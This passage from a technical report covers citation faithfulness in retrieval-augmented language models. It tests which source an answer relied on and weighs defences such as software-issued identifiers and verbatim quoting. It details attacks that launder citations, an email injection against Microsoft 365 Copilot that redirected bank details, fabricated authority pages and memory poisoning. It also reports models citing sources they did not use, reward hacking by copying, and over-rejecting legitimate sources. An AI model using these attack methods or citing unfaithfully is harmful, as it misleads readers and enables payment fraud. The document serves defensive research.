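The email's influence is $0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01} + 0.08\ln\frac{0.08}{0.97} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.02}$, or about $4.05 - 0.20 + 0 = 3.85$. The gap is $3.85 - 0.10 = 3.75$, so the answer depends far more on the email than on the registry entry it cites. If the assistant had cited the email, the gap would be zero.

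Removing the registry entry makes 9082 more likely, so the entry's small influence works against the answer. KL measures the size of a change but not its direction. A signed version, $\ln p(y \mid Q, S) - \ln p(y \mid Q, S \setminus \{S_i\})$ for the answer $y$, gives the email 4.50 and the registry −0.07. Guo also uses this version, but the printed formula reverses the two terms. An auditor should calculate both KL and the signed version, since a source that made an answer less likely can hardly be the one the model relied on for it.

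The gap is also close to zero when no source influenced the answer. If the model answers "Berlin" from memory, removing any one document changes almost nothing, so every influence is close to zero and so is the gap, even though the citation is post-rationalized. The auditor should therefore report the cited source's own influence next to the gap.

It is hard to set a general threshold for a suspicious gap. On untampered answers, Guo found that the 95th percentile of the gap was at or below zero for one small model, but 14.7 for Phi-4-mini and 101.8 for Qwen3-4B. Guo concludes that the ordinary citations of Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B are poorly grounded. That may be right, but the measure adds up changes over all the tokens, and removing a source can also change an answer's wording without changing its facts. An auditor who cares about an account number should measure the source's influence on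 its digits alone.

Many commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. In that case, the auditor can ask the question, say, fifty times with the source and fifty times without it, and compare how often the claim appears. This is less precise and takes more queries, but it requires only the model's answers.

### When sources overlap or depend on each other

Suppose the fraudster sends the same email twice. With both copies in the context, the model gives 9082 a probability of 0.94 and 4417 a probability of 0.04. Removing one copy leaves the other, so the probabilities return to those in the first row of the table, and each copy has an influence of only about 0.01. The registry entry might have an influence of 0.05 because it still shifts the probabilities slightly in the opposite direction. That would make it the most influential source, so an answer that wrongly cites it would have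 a causal citation gap of zero. Removing both emails together would give an influence of about 4.1.

Such repetition is common in real documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined two benchmarks of questions about long documents with text, tables and charts. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions relied on a fact that the document also stated outside the place marked as the source. The share was over half for questions about financial reports, where the same figure appears in several statements. In a firm's files, a supplier's account number is probably on every invoice from that supplier.

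Yuan and colleagues then took questions of this kind that four models had answered correctly and masked the marked place. Between 76% and 94% of the answers survived. When they masked every copy they knew of, only 20–53% did. A test that removes one place would therefore have missed a dependence on the document in 41–56% of these cases. These figures are based on only 25 to 32 questions per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest survival rates, so using a more capable model does not solve the problem. Masking worked much better for facts that appeared in only one place, where 11–33% of answers survived.

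The remedy is to remove all sources that contain the same fact together. When Yuan and colleagues used software to find the copies, masking them recovered 78% of the difference between masking one place and masking all the copies they had annotated. But if the answer changes only when both the registry entry and the invoice are gone, the test shows that the model depends on the number being somewhere in its context, not which of the two sources it used.

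Deletion also misleads when sources work together. Suppose one email reports that Halden has moved its account to a new bank, and another gives the new account number. The model needs both to answer, so removing either has a large effect. If the answer cites only the first email, the gap between the two effects may be close to zero, even though the second email supplied the number.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a more careful way to divide the credit. It is the average change in the answer when a source is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the sources one by one. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) lists its attractive properties, including equal credit for documents that contribute equally. Two copies of an email would split the credit equally, whereas deleting one source at a time gives them almost none.

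But two emails that are useless without each other would also get half each, so the Shapley value is the same whether either one is enough or both are needed. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to look at the results for each email alone and for the pair. An exact calculation also needs a run for every subset of the sources, which means 32 runs for five sources and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers the method feasible only for small numbers of documents.

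### Looking inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss argue that no test of this kind is enough, because a model can produce the same text whether a fact came from a document or from its training data. They therefore used activation patching, which copies the model's internal activity between runs, in this case runs with relevant and irrelevant documents.

Van Dort and Heuss took their questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions. One example is a question about the capital of Uganda. The relevant document states that Kampala is the capital, and the distractor is a sentence of the same form about something else. It was much easier to stop Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from citing than to make it start, so they infer that several conditions have to hold together before the model adds a citation.

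One of these conditions seems to be a matching name. Early in its processing, the model adds information to its representation of "Uganda" where the word appears in the document, and this information then reaches the same word in the question. The question is identical in both runs, so any difference in activity at that word must come from the document. Copying the activity at that word was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour.

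The experiment can't show whether the model cites any document with the right name in it, because in these pairs the document that names Uganda also answers the question, and the distractor does neither. The model could therefore pick the relevant document by matching names. A better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. Khan and Bhuyan's planted passages are similar, and the model they tested did sometimes rely on matching words, but it was a different model from this one.

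Van Dort and Heuss also steered the model by scaling the components they had found. Reducing the ones that citing depends on to 0.6 of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 spurious citations and made the answers slightly less accurate. Across all of PopQA, turning the components up produced more correct citations and a few more spurious ones, while turning them down reduced both. The components seem to control how readily the model cites, whether or not a citation is deserved.

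On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require several documents each, scaling up the same components by a factor of 1.2 raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that citing and answering are separate processes, although the scoring only checked whether an answer contained the right string, which longer answers are more likely to do.

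Steering can't make a citation faithful, because when an engineer adds a citation by amplifying one of the model's internal components, the reader learns nothing new about where the answer came from.

### Changing the facts in a source

Van Dort and Heuss are right that a single answer can't reveal reliance. But reliance concerns what would happen if the source were different, so an auditor can test it by changing the source, without access to the model's internals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this by changing facts instead of deleting them. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and its memory if it repeated the original.

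Six open models drew 1.2–15.7% of their claims from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. The rate was 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B, and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model that van Dort and Heuss studied. The four larger models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages.

The substitution results also show that deletion is weak at detecting memory. Abbas and colleagues used these results as labels to test how well other methods identified claims that came from memory. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When a passage is removed, the model can still fill in the same number from memory or from another passage, whereas a false number forces it to choose between the altered passage and those other sources.

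The rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the year was moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% did when it was moved by 120 to 200. The model presumably rejects absurd dates where it would have accepted plausible ones, so some of these cases reflect the implausible date rather than a habit of ignoring sources. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the number in the passage and added that it seemed wrong.

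The edit also has to change the number everywhere it appears. In their first version, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could take the original year from a title and appear to have remembered it. Editing the titles as well roughly halved the rates. The test also works only for claims that contain a number, and it discards the 19–24% of cases in which the answer contains neither the original nor the edited number.

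In the same experiment, an entailment model compared each claim from Qwen2.5-7B with the passage it cited, but could not tell the two groups of claims apart. It must have failed to detect the changed digits. Abbas and colleagues attribute the result to a model's tendency, when answering from memory, to cite passages that agree with it. That can't be the reason here, because they had removed the original number from every passage, and none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained it. For an account number, the auditor should compare the digits directly.

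Access to the model's internals might still help with questions that changing the input does not answer, such as which of two identical copies the model read, or why it chose a particular citation. It might also allow a check without a second run, though the evidence for that is discouraging so far. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues found compares the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, and it mostly reflects what the model could produce without them. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number unaided for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. They did not test methods that read attention or hidden states. Van Dort and Heuss traced how the model decides to cite, but their work does not yet provide a way to tell whether a given citation is faithful.

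The model behind the accounts assistant has almost certainly never seen Halden's account number in training, so the auditor mainly needs to find out which source the number came from. The auditor can put a different invented number in each source, for example 5520 in the registry entry and 7731 on the invoice. If the assistant answers 7731 and cites the registry, the citation is wrong, regardless of how the model produced the answer. If it answers 5520 and cites the registry, it relied on the registry in that run, though it might choose differently when the sources agree. Changing only the registry entry and then only the invoice gives some idea of how much the conflict between the sources affects the assistant's choice. The auditor should run these tests in a copy of the system with the payment tool disconnected, since the assistant may act on the invented numbers.

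## How attackers forge or redirect citations

In the planting probe, a few copied words were sometimes enough to move a citation to a passage that did not support the claim. An outsider who writes to the accounts mailbox can also choose words that mislead the model. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US research organisation MITRE, has included an entry on manipulated citations since March 2025. The entry lists three variants: a wrong citation, a made-up citation, and a correct citation of data that the attacker supplied. Guo says the entry also lists authority bias, in which a source gets more weight than it deserves. It does not, but authority bias is a useful addition because a source can exist, contain the claim and still not deserve the reader's trust.

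### What can be false about a citation

| What is false | What the attacker needs | What the reader sees | What the reader finds on opening the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | To write text that the model retrieves, or to publish under a name that models make up | A plausible title or link | Nothing, or a page by the attacker |
| A real source does not contain the claim | To write one retrieved text | A false claim credited to a trusted source | A genuine document without the claim |
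| The attacker wrote the source | To write one retrieved text | A false claim with an accurate citation | The claim, as cited |
| The source has undue authority | To publish pages that look reputable, or to write once to the assistant's memory | A recommendation that seems well founded | Pages that agree with it |

Models invent sources even when no attacker is involved, as Rao and colleagues found in their audit of links. An attacker can exploit this by publishing something under the invented name. According to MITRE, different models sometimes invent the same names, so an attacker can question one model to learn what another is likely to make up. The security firms Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security demonstrated the risk in 2024 with software packages that ChatGPT recommended but nobody had published. The attacker needs no access to the victim's system, and a link checker would find nothing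 wrong once the page or package exists.

An attacker who can get text into the context can also format part of an email so that the model treats it as a separate document. For example, a fraudster could include what looks like an amendment to the supplier registry, even though the firm has no such document.

If the assistant instead cites the real registry entry for the fraudster's account number, a reader can catch the error by comparing the digits. A false conclusion attributed to a forty-page contract is much harder to catch.

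An attacker can write a false document and let the model cite it accurately, which takes less effort than manipulating the citation. The answer then passes checks that the source exists, supports the claim and was relied on by the model. The reader's only protection is to notice who wrote the source. An employee may be suspicious of bank details in an unexpected email, but she has less reason to doubt a web page with an institutional name and a list of credentials.

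### The Copilot exercise

In August 2024, researchers at the security company Zenity attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, in much the same way as in the Halden example. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, presented the attack at the Black Hat security conference. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* that this attack did not require a compromised email account, unlike several others Bargury demonstrated.

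According to MITRE, the researchers had noticed that Copilot indexed every email a user received, including unopened ones. They questioned Copilot and learned how it separated the parts of its context and the name of its search function. They then wrote an email that a search for a certain company's bank details would retrieve. The email gave the attacker's details instead of the real ones, and the researchers refined its wording by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot. They also disguised the malicious part so that a person who opened the email would be unlikely to notice it.

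When the user asked for the bank details, Copilot retrieved the email. The email's formatting made the false details look like an extract from a real document. The email also instructed Copilot to ignore its other search results and specified how the reference should appear in the answer. It would have the same effect each time a search retrieved it.

The published accounts leave some doubt about what the citation pointed to. In MITRE's record, the injected text instructed Copilot to use and cite the email itself. But Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes an answer that gave the wrong bank details while referring to "legitimate-looking files". Both can be right if the citation specified in the injected text led to a different file when Copilot displayed the answer, though neither account explains how this would have happened.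 In that case, the user saw a false claim credited to a genuine file. If the citation led to the email, it was accurate and only its appearance was misleading.

Zenity Labs also writes that the victim transfers funds to the attacker, but this is part of the scenario. MITRE classifies the case as an exercise, and Lazzaro calls the demonstrations proofs of concept. Microsoft told the news site *The Register* that it was investigating the reports and improving its systems to identify and mitigate such threats. According to Lazzaro, a Microsoft security official told *Wired* that the company was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities. Microsoft did not confirm a fix in either statement. The exercise shows that the attack could work on a commercial product in 2024, but not how often it would succeed or whether it would work on Copilot now.

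### Redirecting a citation to a trusted source

In September 2026, Guo measured how often citation laundering succeeds when the attacker controls a single source. The attacker chooses a false answer and a genuine target document that helps answer the question but contains no evidence for the false answer.

The attacker can write anything in one source but can't change the question, the model, the search or the other sources. At least one of those other sources still supports the correct answer. An attack succeeds if the answer contains the false claim and cites the target.

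Guo derives three conditions for this. The search must retrieve the attacker's source, the model must give the false answer, and it must cite the target. The chance of success is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{false answer} \mid \text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{cites target} \mid \text{false answer})$$

The main experiments skip the search and always give the model three sources, two genuine and one from the attacker, so the first factor is 1. Guo tested retrieval separately on a collection of about 500 documents. False passages written by a language model were among the top five results 97% of the time, compared with 26% for a one-sentence false claim. Real collections are often much larger, so an attacker may do worse there.

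To make the model give the false answer, Guo had another language model write short encyclopedia-style passages that stated it as fact. Guo then tried them on the reference model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and kept the first that worked, which took about three attempts per question. The passages contained no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would find nothing.

With the passage alone, the model gave the false answer for 55% of questions, but it both gave that answer and cited the target for only 1%. Guo therefore added a sentence that repeated the false answer next to the target's citation marker, which the model tends to copy, and put the target in the position that the model cites most often. With both changes, the model gave the false answer for 68% of questions, up from 1% without an attack. It both gave that answer and cited the target for 13%.

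The last factor in the product is therefore 13/68, or 19%. The model cited the target for 12 of the other 32 questions, or 38%. This makes sense because the target supports the correct answer, so a model that answers correctly has more reason to cite it. The attacker's two aims therefore conflict, because a more convincing false passage gives the model less reason to cite anything else.

### Position and labels

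Without an attack, the reference model cited the first source in 6% of its answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%. The laundering rate is the share of answers that contain the false claim and cite the target. It rose for every version of the attack when Guo moved the target from first to second place. In the version with an explicit instruction to cite the target, it rose from 3% to 13%.

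The target's position doesn't explain all of that increase. Guo also moved the attacker's source to last place, and false answers became more common. Among false answers, the share that cited the target rose from 3 in 20 to 13 in 29 with the instruction, and from 2 in 27 to 6 in 48 with a one-sentence false claim. The position effect is probably real, but these counts are too small to estimate its size.

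Guo also swapped the markers, giving the attacker's source one that had belonged to a genuine source. The model cited that marker in 20% of answers, twice as often as it cited the genuine source under its new marker. Guo concludes that citations follow the marker rather than the content. But the same pattern would appear if the model took the false answer from the attacker's source and correctly cited that source.

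The attack is also harder to carry out in practice than in the experiments, because it depends on position and labels. In Guo's threat model, the attacker can't reorder the other sources or see what the search returns, yet the strongest attack puts the target in second place and names its marker. Guo argues that attackers can influence the order indirectly, for example through titles and dates. A fraudster writing to the accounts mailbox would still have to guess which number the registry entry will have in the context, and the measured rates apply to cases where that guess is right.

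### Differences between models

Guo tested the same passages on five other small models without adapting them. These are the results on MultiModalQA, a set of questions that require combining text and tables:

| Model | Cites target, no attack | False answers, no instruction | Laundering, no instruction | Laundering, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 1% |
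| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 13% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 32% |

Guo's main conclusion is that vulnerability depends on how readily a model cites. The table supports this only for Qwen2-VL-2B, which has nothing to launder because it almost never cites anything. Gemma-4-E4B has by far the highest laundering rates, but without an attack it cites the target less often than three of the other models do. Guo describes it as the model that follows instructions most readily, which seems a better explanation for its 84% rate with an instruction. That doesn't fully explain the 64% rate without one, though copying a marker from the text may be a related tendency.

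A simpler attack works on some models. For Qwen3-4B, a single false sentence with no citation marker produced a laundering rate of 33%, slightly above the 30% for the full attack. This model cites the source in second place so often that it frequently credits that source with a claim from elsewhere. An attacker could benefit from this without knowing anything about the labels.

On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, the highest rate was 80%, again for Gemma with an explicit instruction. But some of these rates include errors that the models make without an attack. Qwen3-4B gave the chosen false answer and cited the target for 12% of questions with no attack, so the attacker caused only about 26 points of its 38% rate under the full attack.

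### Why 13% becomes 5% when causation counts

The reference model's 13% is the share of answers that contain the false claim and cite the target. Guo's full definition of laundering also requires that the attacker's source influenced the answer more than any other source. When Guo removed the sources one at a time, the attacker's source had the most influence in 5 of the 13 cases, a causal rate of 5% overall. In 7 cases the cited target had the most influence, so the causal citation gap was zero and Guo counts the citation as honest.

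That label is misleading because the target contains no evidence for the false answer. These questions require several sources, so the model may have used the target for one step and the attacker's passage for the next. Because the influence measure covers the whole answer, it doesn't show which source supplied the false part.

The 5% probably understates how often the attacker's source supplied the false claim. For simpler versions of the attack, Guo also measured each source's effect on the probability of the false answer alone. The attacker's source had the largest effect in all 20 cases examined for each version, while removing the target changed almost nothing. But when Guo measured effects on the whole answer, the attacker's source ranked first in only 8 of 13 laundering cases with an explicit instruction and 2 of 6 with a one-sentence claim. Guo did not report the narrower measurement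 for the full attack.

The 13% matters more to a reader, because all 13 answers attribute a false claim to a trusted document that does not contain it, whichever source had more influence on the rest of the text. A defence that compares the sources' effects can't detect the 7 cases in which the cited target had the most influence, so influence matters more to someone designing such a defence.

Both figures are uncertain. With 100 questions, 13 successes are consistent with a true rate of roughly 8–21%, and 5 successes with roughly 2–11%. In 5 of the 100 questions, the false answer also appeared elsewhere in the sources, which could have added a success. The study is a single preprint, and its models have at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those behind leading commercial assistants. It shows that one document can redirect citations in some models, but its rates can't be applied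 to a commercial product.

### Manufactured authority

An attacker who can make a false source look reputable doesn't need to redirect the citation. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether search agents would recommend a product or service promoted by fabricated web pages. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced one or three of the ten search results with fabricated pages. They tried six versions of the attack on each question, for a total of 264 attempts on each of 13 models.

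The agents recommended the attacker's choice in 13.4% of attempts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash did in 31.4%. The type of manipulation mattered as much as the model:

| Manipulation | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence in a page | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
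| One page posing as an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| An authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions almost never worked, so these models had apparently become good at ignoring them. Most were much worse at judging whether sources were independent. In the most successful attack, the review and the forum post both depended on the first fabricated page, so they added no evidence of their own. Chen and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often as the number of different sources grew, but repeating the same source didn't help. The pages' rank in the search results made little difference. This is compatible with Guo's position effect, which concerns the sources a model cites, because Chen and colleagues measured what a model recommends.

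Failed attacks sometimes still shifted the answer towards the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues had another model score how far each answer moved, from 0 to 1. When the chain of citing pages failed to win a recommendation, the answer still moved by at least 0.3 in 15% of cases. The figure was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which suggests that only a small part of the 15% is ordinary variation between runs.

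Low rates on these questions did not guarantee good judgement in a separate test, where agents had to decide whether to install add-ons for themselves. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated add-ons in 17 of 18 cases when several sources seemed to agree. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite mistake and rejected a legitimate platform in 8 of 10 cases with no attack. A model can therefore resist manipulation partly because it also distrusts real sources.

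The study assumes the attacker's pages are already in the search results, so its rates don't account for the difficulty of getting them there. It also scores recommendations, not citations. But a reader who followed the citations in a successful attack would find several pages supporting the recommendation, and would have to investigate who published them.

Attackers can also try to change which sources an assistant trusts. Many assistants have a memory, which is text saved from earlier conversations and added to the context of later ones. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were promoting themselves by planting instructions in assistants' memory to treat those companies as trusted sources, a practice known as recommendation poisoning. These attempts alone do not show how often the planted instructions change an assistant's answers.

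An instruction planted in an assistant's memory could be harder to trace than a false document. A company has to get the instruction saved only once, and it may then influence answers weeks later, when the page or message that carried it is no longer in the context. The assistant could favour that company's pages over better ones even when every retrieved document is genuine and every citation is accurate. An auditor who removed the retrieved sources one at a time would not find the cause without also removing the memory.

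## Producing citations that are harder to forge

When the model writes its own citation markers, anything that misleads the model can also make its citations wrong. A developer can make citations harder to forge by having ordinary software do parts of the job, such as issuing the identifiers and copying the quotations.

### Identifiers issued by software

The software gives each retrieved document an identifier before the model sees it, and rejects any citation whose identifier it did not issue. This rules out invented sources. It also helps when a fraudster formats part of an email to look like a separate registry document. The whole email has one identifier, so the only valid way to cite the fake document is to cite the email.

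Guo's strongest attack depended on naming the target's marker correctly, and outsiders can easily guess markers that are small numbers. Using new random identifiers for each question should prevent that. Guo did not test this, and it would probably do little for a model like Qwen3-4B, which often cites the source listed second even when it has no marker to copy.

Anthropic sells a version of this to developers who use its Claude models. The developer sends documents with the question, and software divides them into sentences. The model writes its citations in a fixed internal format. Software converts each citation into a document number and a position in the text, and copies the cited words from the document so the model does not retype them.

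In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to this feature, stated that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version no longer includes that sentence, though it describes the same mechanism. An Anthropic tutorial similarly states that the feature will not return citations to documents or locations that the developer did not provide. The current guide also warns developers who ask for specific fields that the interface guarantees neither a value nor a citation for each one, so the firm's own software has to detect when the assistant gives an account number without a citation.

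The guide does not guarantee that the cited passages support the claims, although it describes them that way. Suppose the assistant answers that Halden's account ends in 9082 and cites a sentence in the registry entry that gives the number as 4417. The pointer is valid because the sentence exists, but the sentence does not support the answer. A valid pointer also does not show that the model relied on the passage, because the model still selects which passage to cite.

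A valid pointer can also have a misleading label. Anthropic's *Search results* covers passages returned by a developer's own search, and each citation displays the source and title that the developer supplied. If the firm's software used an email's subject line as the title, a fraudster could write "Supplier registry: Halden Paper" in the subject line, and the employee would see that as the name of the source. The software should write the label itself, for example "Email from outside the firm". In this format the model can cite only whole blocks of text, so the firm should also put each supplier's bank details in a separate block.

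### Exact quotations and stored copies

A reader can check a claim faster if the citation includes the words meant to support it. "Deterministic quoting", a name the software developer Simon Willison credits to Matt Yeung, is a design that guarantees quotations are direct copies of the source. This prevents invented quotations, but the model can still choose the wrong passage.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* presents FullCite, a system that requires a document identifier and a verbatim quotation after every claim. One version restricts the model's next token so that it can only continue a quotation with words from the source. The paper scored each quotation out of 100 for its overlap with the reference evidence. The restriction raised the average score in five of six combinations of model and dataset, compared with only asking for exact quotations.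 The best result was 55, for Qwen3-8B on ASQA, up from 13. In the sixth combination, Gemma-3-12B on biomedical questions, the score fell from 29 to 21.

Another version of FullCite lets the model write freely, then replaces each near-quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. It accepts a match if the Jaccard similarity is at least 0.7 (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts). This worked better than the restriction in most cases, but it is dangerous for account numbers. Suppose the registry reads "Halden Paper account ends in 4417" and the model quotes it as "Halden Paper account ends in 9082". The sentences share five of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71. The software would replace the misquotation with the genuine sentence, removing the evidence that the model had changed the number, but the answer above it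 would still give 9082. For bank details, the software should allow only differences in spacing.

*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about more than 100,000 research papers by quoting them verbatim. Its small extraction model outperformed general LLMs, but only 65% of the words it selected were among those human annotators had marked as evidence, and it found 45% of the marked words. The answers contain only text from the papers, but they may still omit important evidence.

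Both pointers and quotations depend on the source staying the same. A pointer to characters 20 to 36 of a registry entry will point to different words if someone later adds a line above them. The software should therefore store a copy of every text the model reads, in a place where neither the agent nor people who send it email can change it. It can also store a hash, a short code calculated from the text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can then use the copy to see what the model read and the hash to check whether the source has changed since. If the registry entry was already false when the assistant retrieved it, the copy will contain the same false number.

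### Correcting citations after the answer

Some systems correct the model's citations after it has written its answer. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes one such system for a question-answering product. Human auditors had found that for one model, about 80% of the facts missing from the cited source were in another document the system had retrieved. Changing the citation was enough to fix those errors.

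Their software cuts the answer into pieces at its citation markers. If a piece has two citations, the software scores every retrieved document for similarity to that piece and attaches the best two. It does not change the text of the answer. The simplest score counts shared words, and another version also considers how well the document fits the question:

$$\text{score} = 0.8 \times \text{word match} + 0.2 \times \text{fit to the question}$$

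With this second score, the share of answers that met the auditors' standard rose by 15.5% in relative terms. The correction took about 0.015 seconds per piece. A specially trained matching model gained 15.8% but took 0.389 seconds. Asking an LLM to choose the source gained only 1.9% and took almost 1.6 seconds.

The test had only 50 questions, so a gain of 15.8% is at most six or seven more answers. Correction can also make results worse. Another model did 21% better than the first one without correction, but the formula above cut that lead to 10.5%, a loss of about four answers. Developers would have to test the method on the model they use.

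None of these tests included an attacker. Guo points out that a repaired citation can look right while the attacker still controls the answer. If the assistant cites the registry for 9082, a support check should fail and warn the firm. A successful repair changes the citation to the fraudster's email, which does contain 9082, so a later support check will pass even though the account number is still the fraudster's.

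Repair can also replace an accurate citation with one that makes the claim look more trustworthy. Suppose the assistant writes "Halden Paper's account ends in 9082" and cites the email, which says only "please use 9082 from now on". The email shares one word with the answer. The registry entry, "Halden Paper's account ends in 4417", shares five, so a system that counts shared words would move the citation to the registry. The employee would then lose her only clue that the number came from an email. The software should therefore check whether the cited source supports the claim before and after any repair, and keep a record of the original citation.

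### Choosing the evidence before writing

The software can also decide which passages count as evidence before the model writes the answer. If it selects them only by how well they fit the question, the fraudster's email may still be among them. For bank details, the firm can instead accept only the supplier registry as evidence. The model then answers in a fresh context that contains the registry entry and no email. For a single number, the software can copy the registry field straight into the answer.

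Such a rule protects against more than the other designs, because it also stops the assistant from accurately repeating and citing a false email. But someone has to write a rule for each kind of question, and many questions have no single authoritative source. For example, the assistant has to search the mailbox to tell an employee whether Halden has complained about late payment. The rule also makes the registry a more valuable target, since a fraudster who persuades the finance staff to update it no longer has to mislead the assistant.

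For broader questions, checking the draft against its sources may be more practical. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system built around verification significantly improved citation quality with five open models on four datasets, while keeping the answers correct. As with CiteFix, better citations in ordinary use do not show that the system would withstand an attack.

### Checks tested against citation laundering

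Guo tested three checks that run while the system is in use. The first is a perplexity filter, which looks for unnatural text in the sources. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p$ is the probability the model gave to each one. A perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

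Clean text had a perplexity of 10.3, and false passages written by a language model had a perplexity of 12.2. Cruder attacks built from fixed sentences scored between 23 and 183, so a filter would easily catch them. Guo gives the range for natural text as 10.3 to 14.7 and concludes that the model-written passages are indistinguishable from natural text. The version of the text closest to the full attack scored 14.7, the top of that range. Perplexity probably varies much more in a real mailbox, which contains invoices, signatures and several languages.

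For the second check, Guo had an independent LLM decide whether each cited source supported its claim. With no attack, it rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations (59%), so Guo considers it unusable. Many of the errors involved sentences such as "this information is from [S2]", which contain no fact to check. Skipping these sentences would let an attacker evade the check, because the sentence Guo adds to the false passage is of the same kind.

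The 59% probably overstates the false-positive rate. The model under test answered only 46% of these questions correctly without an attack, so some of the rejected citations may really have lacked support. A laundered citation is by definition one whose source does not support the claim, so a checker can reject it by reading only that source. Guo argues that support checking fails in principle because it can't tell which source caused the answer, but rejecting the citation doesn't require knowing that. The checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers in the full attack. This implementation's weakness is its false alarms, which matter less for an account number because ordinary software can compare the digits.

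Guo's own defence, causal source verification, deletes each source in turn to calculate the causal citation gap. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the defence flags the answer, removes the most influential source and has the model answer again. This takes four passes through the model with three sources, and would take eleven with ten.

| Attack on the reference model | Laundering before | Laundering after | Laundered answers flagged | False-positive rate |
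|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence false claim | 6% | 4% | 33% | 11.4% |
| Explicit instruction | 13% | 3% | 77% | 6.4% |
| Full attack, without instructions | 13% | 7% | 46% | 15.2% |
| Full attack, adapted to the defence | 21% | 12% | 43% | Not reported |

A false positive makes the software discard the source that mattered most, which may be the right one. This did little damage in Guo's tests, where accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%. About 40% of flagged answers became correct on the second attempt. A faster variant needs only three passes in some cases, but it flagged 46% of the laundered answers under explicit instructions, down from 77%.

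This defence can't flag the 7 laundered answers in which the cited source had the most influence. A support check might catch most of them, but Guo did not test the two checks together.

The defence fails on models that cite heavily, so Guo acknowledges that it helps most where it is least needed. Guo normally sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the gap on clean answers, which flags about 5% of them. On Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B, ordinary answers already have such large gaps that this threshold catches no attacks. Lowering the threshold to zero gives false-positive rates of 28–45%.

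Guo also designed an attack against this defence, shown in the last row of the table. The false passage now also quoted the trusted source's opening sentence and credited it correctly, to give that source more influence on the answer. The defence flagged almost the same share of laundered answers as before, but the new attack produced more of them because the model cited the trusted source more often. After the defence had run, 12% of answers were still laundered, close to the 13% from the original attack with no defence. Guo's attacker controls only one source, and a fraudster who sends the same email twice could do better, since removing one copy leaves the other in place.

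### Rewarding faithful citation in training

A model might need fewer of these checks if its training rewarded faithful citation. According to *CTRL-RAG* (2026), the usual citation reward is the share of required citation markers that appear in the answer. A model can earn the full reward by putting the right markers next to the wrong claims.

Rewarding a model for writing sentences that the retrieved passages support can also make its answers worse. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with such a reward. On ASQA, the share of supported sentences rose from 87% to 99%, but the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14 and accuracy fell from 46% to 28%. The proportion of text copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%. Copied sentences are almost always supported, so copying was an easy way to earn the reward. When Pham and colleagues penalised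 copying, the model declined to answer 65% of the questions.

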